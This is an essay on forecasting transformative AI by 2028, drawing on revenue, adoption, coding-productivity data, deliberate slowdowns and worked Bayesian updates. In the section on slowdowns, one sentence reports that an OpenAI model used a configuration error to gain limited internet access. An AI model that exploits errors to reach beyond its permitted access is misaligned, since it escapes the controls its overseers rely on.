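The growth rate matters much more than the exact starting point. If OpenAI's revenue had been $70 billion and grew 3x a year, it would reach the target less than seven weeks sooner.

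Anthropic's revenue rose by 1,089% in 2025, to $4.59 billion, and by about 1,200% in the first nine months of 2026 compared with the same months a year earlier, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. But the company started from a small base, with revenue of $41 million in 2023, and its quarterly growth has slowed from more than 140% to about 47%. Anthropic warned investors that its growth rate "may not be sustainable", as Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* reports.

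The supply of computing power also makes tenfold growth hard to repeat. Over those nine months, Anthropic's revenue grew 13-fold while its spending on computing and infrastructure grew 4.3-fold, so each dollar of that spending brought in about three times as much revenue as before. Without another gain like that, ten times the revenue would need about ten times the computing. The computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown only 2.5x a year.

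Revenue may not grow even 3x a year. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was nearly three times what it had been a year earlier, but then its run rate stayed flat for two months, largely because customers were unimpressed by its GPT-6.2 model. If OpenAI stayed at $50 billion while Anthropic tripled, the two would reach a combined $293 billion after a year, compared with $393 billion if both tripled. Price cuts also make tripling harder, since a company that halves its prices has to sell six times as much to triple its revenue.

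Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on Anthropic's share sale, had an incentive to be optimistic, but it still projected revenue growth below 3x. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Launches $100 Billion IPO Worth $1.4 Trillion… Or $1.0 Trillion* (2026) gives the bank's revenue projections as $52 billion in 2026, $136 billion in 2027 and over $600 billion by 2030. The 2026 figure already looks low. Anthropic had booked $33.2 billion by the end of September, so it would need $18.8 billion in the last quarter to reach $52 billion, and its run rate of $81 billion comes to about $20 billion a quarter. Growth could also speed up again if new models can do work that today's models can't.

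Some customers may be buying only because AI is cheap. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, and demand might fall if it raised prices enough to cover its costs. Low prices explain less of Anthropic's growth. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company slipped back to an operating loss that quarter, but of only $567 million.

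AI revenue of $1.18 trillion, or 1% of world output, wouldn't make AI transformative. A good part of it could be money that companies now spend on other software. World output also counts only the value each business adds, so a company's revenue overstates its contribution by whatever it pays suppliers. Revenue can also understate AI's contribution, because a system that does $100 worth of work for $10 adds only $10 to revenue.

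A forecaster might think revenue growth this fast was 60% likely if transformative AI is coming by 2035 and 40% likely if it isn't. That likelihood ratio of 1.5 would raise a 20% forecast to 27%. If her forecast already accounts for the benchmark results, revenue growth is weaker evidence, because she should expect better models to sell well in either case. A ratio of 1.2 would raise the forecast to 23%.

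### Who uses AI and who profits from it

Much of Anthropic's growth comes from existing customers. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports a net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning these customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year also rose, from just over 950 to more than 11,900. A company that buys nine times as much of a product after a year has probably found a use for it, so this is better evidence than a survey of managers' enthusiasm for AI.

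Adoption across the whole economy is moving much more slowly. The US Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they used AI in producing goods or services. It now asks about AI in any business function, which includes a bookkeeper drafting emails with a chatbot. Combining the two series would make the change in wording look like a sudden rise in adoption. On the new question alone, the share of businesses reporting AI use rose from 18% to 22% in eight months.

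If adoption grows by half a percentage point a month, half of American firms would use AI by about 2031. If it follows an S-shaped curve through the same two figures, they would do so about 16 months sooner. But the share of firms using AI counts a bakery and a bank equally, and it doesn't change when a firm goes from one user to ten thousand. The Census figures are therefore compatible with Anthropic's revenue if a fairly small group of firms is rapidly increasing its use.

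Companies that use AI don't seem to be earning much more as a result. In August 2026 the consultancy McKinsey found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit was flat at 37%, although more large companies were using AI agents widely. The agents may not help, or competition may be forcing companies to pass the savings on to customers. If every law firm cuts its costs by 10% and lowers its fees by the same dollar amount, clients gain but no firm reports a higher profit. The 37% figure also doesn't capture growth at companies that already reported an effect, since a company whose gain rises from 1% to 10% is counted the same way both times.

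### Much more code, slightly more software

AI should have raised output first in programming, where researchers can follow the work from the first line of code to the finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined each developer's activity with records of AI use, and compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar ones who hadn't. Their main measure was commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history.

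Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits by 40%. The cumulative increase reached 140% with agents that work alongside the programmer and 180% with agents that work on their own. But the same developers started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan. LeadDev's *AI isn't making developers more productive* (2026) reports 741% more code written but only 20% more releases. On four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps and no increase in total usage.

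At one company with a "2x mandate" for its developers, human review became a bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tracks the company's pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally checks before they become part of the product. AI came to write about 90% of them, and their number rose to 3.1 times the level of early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, so about nine times as many went through with no human review.

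The company kept up mostly by letting work bypass its human reviewers, who didn't get faster. AI-written changes were just as likely to be accepted as other changes, but took 22% longer from start to finish. Neither result shows whether customers got a better product. Pull requests come between commits and releases, so a threefold rise in pull requests is compatible with the much smaller rise in releases on GitHub.

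Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by saying that people are the weak link. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace the other, and a value that low means that each is of little use without more of the other. In the standard formula, with equal weights for simplicity:

output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

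The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25, and both inputs start at 1. If AI effort rises to 2.8 while human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26% in total, so even a perfect coding model would add almost nothing to the gain already reached at 2.8.

By the same formula, if AI took over enough reviewing, testing and planning to double what the human side can handle, output would rise to about 2.3 times its original level. A small gain in releases today is therefore a poor guide to the gain after AI can do this work, though it is decent evidence that AI can't yet do it well enough or that companies don't yet let it.

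Other explanations are less interesting. Agents may commit their work in smaller pieces, which would raise the number of commits without more work getting done. Much useful software never reaches an app store because companies write it for their own staff. Total app usage also depends partly on how many hours people want to spend on their phones, which better programming tools can't increase.

Gains of this size would be hard to see in national figures. If software made up 3% of an economy and AI permanently raised software output by 30%, the economy would get a one-time boost of 0.9%. Spread over three years, that would add 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, which ordinary changes in growth from year to year could easily hide.

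### Young workers

AI might lead employers to stop hiring beginners before they dismiss experienced staff. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen look for this pattern in payroll records. In August 2026 they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers.

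Remote work could explain some of the gap. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly done at a computer, and many can be done from home. Beginners learn less from colleagues they never meet, so employers with remote teams may prefer experienced staff whether or not AI can do the work. To separate the two causes, economists could look at exposed jobs that people do on site, such as call centre work. If young workers are losing ground there too, remote work isn't the whole explanation. The timing of the gap is of limited help in identifying its cause, because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, just as interest rates were rising and technology companies were cutting back on hiring.

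Employment can also rise or fall as AI improves. If AI halves the time a programming job takes and customers respond by ordering twice as much software, employers need the same number of programmers. If they order only 50% more, employers need a quarter fewer. Neither falling nor steady employment is therefore a reliable sign of how capable AI is.

Even if AI has caused the whole gap, the gap shows only that AI can do some of the tasks that companies used to give to beginners, which is far short of transformative AI. Someone who thinks such a gap was 66% likely by now if transformative AI is coming by 2035, and 60% likely if it isn't, should raise their probability of transformative AI by 2035 from 20% to about 21.6%.

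### Slow adoption or exaggerated ability?

People who expect transformative AI soon usually say that today's models can already do much more than companies use them for. Before an AI agent can settle claims, an insurer has to change its contracts, give the agent access to private data and decide who is liable for its mistakes. Factory owners took decades to redesign their plants around the electric motor. If the need to reorganize is the main obstacle, output could rise quickly once companies have done so, even if models stopped improving.

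Sceptics reply that the models are worse at real jobs than their scores suggest. Reorganizing the office wouldn't have helped the models that fell short on Epoch AI's office tasks. On this view, companies still have people check the models' work because they have seen mistakes get through when nobody does. AI-written code takes longer to get through review, which fits this explanation, although cautious reviewers would also cause that delay.

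Both explanations are probably right for some jobs. The figures so far don't show which is more common, but better data could. If companies kept using the same model for two years and their output per worker kept rising, slow adoption must have been holding them back. If output jumped within weeks of a new model arriving, with nothing else changed, the limits of the old model were holding them back. Either test would have to count the hours people spend checking and repairing AI's work. It would also have to measure output that customers use, because commits and lines of code are too easy to produce.

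If slow adoption is the main obstacle, start-ups that build everything around AI from their first day should soon produce several times as much per worker as their older competitors, because they have no old procedures to replace. AI companies are a poor test of this, since their revenue per employee depends heavily on how many chips they have. Start-ups in accounting, insurance and construction would be better. If start-ups have a 50% chance of showing this advantage by the end of 2028 when transformative AI is coming by 2035, and a 20% chance when it isn't, seeing it would raise a 20% forecast of transformative AI by 2035 to 38%, and not seeing it would lower the forecast to 13.5%.

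## Combining the evidence into one forecast

Most of the examples so far started at 20% and applied one likelihood ratio. A forecaster who multiplied all those ratios would be far too confident, because many of them rest on the same facts and they don't all concern the same milestone. Working in a fixed order avoids most of these problems.

1. Write down the milestone and the date.
2. Choose a starting probability and note which evidence it already includes.
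3. Put evidence that shares a cause into one group.
4. Give each group a single likelihood ratio.
5. Move each ratio towards 1 to allow for measurement error.
6. Forecast separately with and without a deliberate slowdown, then combine the two.
7. Change each number in turn to see how much the answer depends on it.
8. Record the forecast in a form that somebody can score.

The example below applies these steps to the claim that AI will be able to take over AI research by the end of 2028. Every probability and likelihood ratio in it is illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

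### The claim and the starting point

"Take over" here means that the superhuman AI researcher exists, so a company would rather keep the AI than the world's best human researchers. The claim is about ability, and it would be true even if the company kept all its staff to supervise the AI. Anthropic had not reached this point in October 2026. People still controlled its research and used AI mainly as an assistant, although The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

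The 20% should also be tied to a date. Suppose a reader arrived at it in January 2026, assuming that nobody would deliberately slow AI down. She had followed AI news but had never thought about interest rates. Her ratios for AI progress and the economy should then cover only evidence that appeared in 2026, while her ratio for markets can cover everything she has learned about them since that January, including evidence from before 2026.

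Specialists' forecasts give a rough check. Kokotajlo, who has some of the shortest timelines in the field, began the year with a median of late 2029 for the automated coder, an easier milestone, according to the AI Futures Project. In the spring, a commenter on the project's update put full automation of AI research at 25% by mid-2028 and 50% by early 2031, which implies about 30% by the end of 2028. Adjusting this 30% for benchmark results from early 2026 would count them twice, because the commenter had already seen them. The commenter later decided that the figures didn't accurately reflect their views, which they called not that stable on reflection. If a specialist's numbers move that easily, there is little point in arguing over whether a forecast should be 20% or 22%.

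### Five groups of evidence

| Evidence | Illustrative ratio | Forecast so far |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | | 20% |
| Compute, efficiency and benchmarks | 2 | 33% |
| Research acceleration | 2 | 50% |
| Economic data | 0.9 | 47% |
| Markets | 0.8 | 42% |
| Personal behaviour | 1 | 42% |

The first row of evidence combines compute, efficiency and benchmarks because more compute and better methods produce higher benchmark scores. Someone who knows how well the newest models perform has already seen most of the effect of the compute behind them. A reader who gave each of the three a separate ratio of 2, and left the other rows unchanged, would finish at 74%. This double counting would move her forecast by more than all the evidence in the table does. AI's results in mathematics belong in the same group, since the same models produced them.

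The research acceleration row overlaps with the first row. METR's main public figure comes from an index of benchmarks, so the likelihood ratio has to be estimated with the year's benchmark results already known. Suppose that, given those results, a large AI-driven speed-up by now was 80% likely if the claim is true and 30% likely if it is false. A perfect measurement that found such a speed-up would then have a likelihood ratio of about 2.7.

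Anthropic's redactions make METR's measurement far from perfect, but METR published a list of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see which conclusions they have to take on trust. With the reliability assumed for METR's report in earlier examples (70% against 10%), the ratio falls from 2.7 to 2.1, which the table rounds to 2. OpenAI's aim of building an AI researcher by March 2028 falls inside the period, but it adds nothing further because it is a target, and OpenAI presumably chose it after looking at the same kind of internal evidence.

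Economic data gets a ratio just below 1. Fast revenue growth slightly favours the claim, while the small increase in finished software slightly counts against it. Revenue is also hard to connect to any level of ability. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI companies, then about $20 billion and growing 4.1x a year, to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. That is most of today's world output, and the group noted that nobody knows how much revenue would indicate AGI.

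Bond prices should be weak evidence about what happens inside a few companies before 2029, unless investors expect enormous growth or a disaster soon afterwards. The ratio of 0.8 is therefore closer to that of the reader who doubted markets than to that of the reader who trusted them. The ratio for unpaid pensions was so close to 1 that the forecast in the table doesn't change.

Expert forecasts have no row because they overlap too much with the first two groups, but readers can compare their own result with those forecasts at the end.

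### Deliberate slowdowns

The 42% assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but companies and governments might. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because people's choices change the risk. Those choices can also change when transformative AI arrives.

Several companies slowed down briefly in 2026. In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow the pace of releases, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Shelving a release keeps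 a model from customers, but it may not delay transformative AI at all, because the forecast is about what a company has in its own data centres.

Anthropic acted earlier in the process, delaying pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better security and alignment and was not reacting to an incident. Smaller-scale research continues, and Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following.

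Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to make future models more capable.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that new versions of the company's Fable and Mythos models came out that month as usual. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its filing to sell shares. A false statement in that filing would carry legal risk, so even this critic believes something was delayed.

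Even if Anthropic does everything it has announced, the effect on a 2028 forecast is small. Suppose the chance that AI can take over research is rising by 15 percentage points a year around the end of 2028. A six-week delay at the leading company would then lower the forecast by less than two points. The 14-day wait probably matters even less. With four new frontier models a year, researchers would spend eight weeks a year using the previous model for this work. If that model is 90% as useful, they would lose less than a week of progress a year.

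Amodei wants Congress to make the wait mandatory for every leading company and set it at 60 to 90 days. If a new model came out every three months, a 90-day wait would keep researchers permanently one model behind. Eleven weeks after his first essay on the subject, there were no new laws and no real enforcement, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't.

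The worked example gives a deliberate slowdown a 30% chance, and gives AI only a 15% chance of taking over research by the end of 2028 if one happens. Combining the two cases gives:

0.7 × 42% + 0.3 × 15% = 34%

The slowdown in this calculation has to be far larger than anything companies did in 2026. If the reader's forecast for the end of 2027 is 15% without a slowdown, then the slowdown has to delay progress by a whole year to bring her end-of-2028 forecast down to 15%. That would probably take a law, or an agreement between companies or countries.

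In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies called on the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. They wrote that these tools don't exist yet. Competition with China is another obstacle. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making AI safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei, whom he quotes, still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A reader could reasonably put the chance of a year-long slowdown well below 30%.

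Slowdowns are also more likely when AI looks close to taking over research, because that is when people become frightened. Suppose the overall chance of a slowdown stays at 30%, but rises to 45% in the cases where AI would otherwise take over research in time. If a slowdown prevents the same share of those cases as before (about two in three), the final forecast is 30%, four points lower than if a slowdown were equally likely in every case.

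Some of the most alarming published forecasts leave out the possibility of a slowdown. Lifland and colleagues expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Zvi says his timelines would also lengthen if companies or governments limited the pace. Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year continues the recent acceleration, so it doesn't include a slowdown either. Metaculus forecasts should include that possibility, because the questions resolve on what actually happens. A reader has to convert one kind of forecast before comparing it with the other. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 55% chance without a slowdown. If a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening and would reduce the milestone's chance to 15%, the overall chance is 43%, which makes the milestone slightly unlikely rather than slightly likely.

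### Which numbers matter most

The next table changes one number at a time and shows the forecast before slowdowns, which was 42%.

| Number | Low value | High value | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 10% | 30% | 24% to 55% |
| Compute, efficiency and benchmarks | 1.2 | 3 | 30% to 52% |
| Research acceleration | 1.2 | 3 | 30% to 52% |
| Markets | 0.5 | 1 | 31% to 47% |
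| Economic data | 0.7 | 1 | 36% to 44% |
| Personal behaviour | 0.98 | 1.05 | 41% to 43% |

The starting probability affects the forecast more than any single group of evidence does, although people rarely argue about it. The chance of a slowdown also matters, since raising it from 10% to 60% lowers the final forecast from 39% to 26%.

Errors in these numbers can easily point the same way, since a person who is too impressed by benchmarks will probably also be too impressed by METR's report. The forecast is 5% with every number at its low value and 80% with every number at its high value. Neither extreme is very plausible, but a forecast of 42% could still be off by more than a few points.

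### A sceptic and a believer

A sceptic and a believer now fill in the same table. Both start at 20%, so any difference between their forecasts comes from how they read the evidence.

| | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, efficiency and benchmarks | 1.3 | 3 |
| Research acceleration | 1.1 | 4 |
| Economic data | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Markets | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Personal behaviour | 1 | 1 |
| Forecast without a slowdown | 17% | 73% |

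The sceptic and the believer disagree in four rows, but research acceleration accounts for half of the gap and the first row for about a third (measured on a logarithmic scale, because ratios multiply). If the sceptic accepted only the believer's ratio for research acceleration, his forecast would rise from 17% to 42%. If he instead accepted both of her ratios for the economy and markets, it would rise only to 24%, still nearly 50 points below hers.

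Their ratios for research acceleration come from two separate judgements, shown here with more invented numbers.

| | Sceptic | Believer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a large speed-up by now, if the claim is true | 70% | 90% |
| Chance of a large speed-up by now, if it is false | 55% | 20% |
| Chance of a report like METR's, if the speed-up is real | 70% | 90% |
| Chance of a report like METR's, if it isn't | 30% | 3% |
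| Likelihood ratio | 1.1 | 4 |

Publishing the evidence that Anthropic redacted would not settle this argument, because it would hardly move the sceptic. Even if he became certain of the speed-up, his ratio would rise only to 0.7/0.55, or about 1.3, because he thinks AI can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them. Publication would matter to the believer, because her ratio would fall from 4 to 1.7 if she trusted METR's report only as much as the sceptic does.

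To change his mind, the believer would need evidence that a speed-up leads to a takeover, such as AI systems producing most of the central ideas behind new models. In the autumn, OpenAI's researchers still credited people with nearly all of those ideas. The first row involves a similar dispute over whether success on clear-cut tasks carries over to tasks that need judgement. METR's newer tests of evaluation design bear directly on that dispute, since designing good tests is part of AI research.

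### What each kind of evidence can do

The table below compares the kinds of evidence for this claim. If the claim were about transformative AI, economic data would be much closer to it and research acceleration further away.

| Evidence | What it measures | Distance from the claim | Main error | How fast it dates | Result that would change a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal behaviour | What people believe | Very far | Reporters choose unusual cases | Over years | Sceptical staff leaving together after an internal test |
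| Expert forecasts | Informed opinion | Depends on the definition | Shared mistakes and wording | Within months | A large revision based on evidence the reader hasn't seen |
| Markets | What investors expect | Far | Many other causes | Within days | Real yields several points higher with no other explanation |
| Training compute | One input to better models | Far | No published figures for 2026's leading models | About a year | Growth stopping, or a sound estimate of how much is enough |
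| Algorithmic efficiency | Compute saved by better methods and data | Far | Estimates range from 1.57x to 60x a year | About a year | Fast gains continuing after compute growth slows |
| Benchmarks and task length | Success on clear-cut tasks | Moderate | Tests favour work that is easy to mark | Within months | Success on long, messy tasks that outsiders choose |
| Research acceleration | Pace of progress at AI companies | Close | Redacted evidence and self-reports | Within months | AI producing most of the central research ideas |
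| Economic data | Sales, use and output | Far, since most effects come later | Slow adoption looks like weak AI | Each quarter | Far more finished work per person, with no extra checking |

The closest evidence also goes out of date quickly. In the spring of 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates for the automated coder more than a year earlier, after only three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the group's timelines were slightly shorter and that, with better models and evidence, it felt "somewhat more confident". The METR report upset those forecasts less than three months later. Readers of an AI forecast from early 2026 should check which of these revisions came after it.

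### Recording the forecast

The reader should record both forecasts, 42% without a slowdown and 34% overall, along with her definition of a slowdown. If governments agree to a year-long pause in 2027, only the 34% forecast can still be scored fairly.

She also needs someone to judge whether the claim came true, because no company is likely to test it by dismissing all its researchers. She could accept the verdict of an outside evaluator that had access to a leading company and had compared research done by AI alone with research done by people.

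The Brier score, a common way to score a forecast, is the squared difference between the probability and the result, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false one as 0, so a lower score is better.

| Forecast | Score if the claim comes true | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic, 17% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Reader, 42% | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Believer, 73% | 0.07 | 0.53 |

One result in 2028 can't show whether the sceptic or the believer forecasts better, since the sceptic could be right to say 17% and still see the claim come true. They would learn more by recording several predictions for 2027, such as how large a speed-up METR would find if it repeated its assessment, or what share of the main ideas in a new model would come from AI. The results might also show them which of their ratios was wrong before the main question is settled.

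### The case for broad timelines

The probability that transformative AI arrives by the end of 2028 is only one point on a timeline. The reader might put 34% on arrival by then, 31% on 2029 to 2032, 20% on 2033 to 2045, and 15% on later or never, which would make her median early 2031. If she told people "2031", most of them would imagine something like 2030 to 2032, although she puts 34% on arrival by the end of 2028 and 35% on after 2032 or never.

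Disagreement among well-informed people is one reason to keep the distribution this broad. If she thinks the sceptic and the believer are equally likely to have read the evidence correctly, she should average their forecasts, which gives 45%, and she has no grounds to be as confident as either of them. Another reason is that the AI Futures Project, which studies the question full time, moved its dates by years within months. Nobody has shown enough knowledge to justify a margin of only a year or two.

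However, someone whose broad timeline gives a little probability to every year will never be clearly wrong, and may stop looking for evidence that could narrow the range. An official who hears "some time between 2027 and 2045" may also plan for 2045 because it suits the budget, even though the same forecast gives a third of its probability to the next two years. Zvi addresses the second problem by saying that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 would allow, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

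### When an update should change a decision

Most small updates don't change what anyone should do. Imagine a charity that could spend $3 million on preparations that would be worth $10 million if AI takes over research by the end of 2028, and nothing otherwise. The spending is worthwhile if:

probability × $10 million > $3 million

The break-even point is 30%, so the charity should wait at 20% and spend the money at 34% or 42%. The evidence of 2026 as a whole therefore changes its decision, but an argument over whether the right figure is 38% or 42% doesn't.

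Even an update that crosses the threshold may not be worth much. At 32% the charity expects to gain $200,000 by spending, and at 28% it expects to lose $200,000. Choosing the wrong forecast would therefore cost it an expected $200,000, which is small compared with the $3 million at stake and may not justify weeks of work.

People who abandon long projects after every new forecast are often making a mistake. Suppose a two-year project would lose all its value if AI took over research before the end of 2028. If the chance of that is 34%, the project keeps 66% of its expected value. Switching to a quicker project that is certain to finish in time makes sense only if it is worth more than 66% of what the long project would be worth if completed in time. If the chance rises to 40%, the threshold falls only to 60%, so a quick project worth half as much is still the wrong choice.

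Small updates can add up to a large one, which people who respond only to dramatic news will miss. The charity could update its record whenever new evidence arrives but review its spending once a quarter, or immediately if the forecast crosses 30%. A government considering a pause needs to act faster, because the tools for a pause may take longer to build than the time left. A 20% chance by the end of 2028 may already be enough to justify starting to build them. If it is, neither the sceptic nor the believer has much reason to wait for the other to change their mind.
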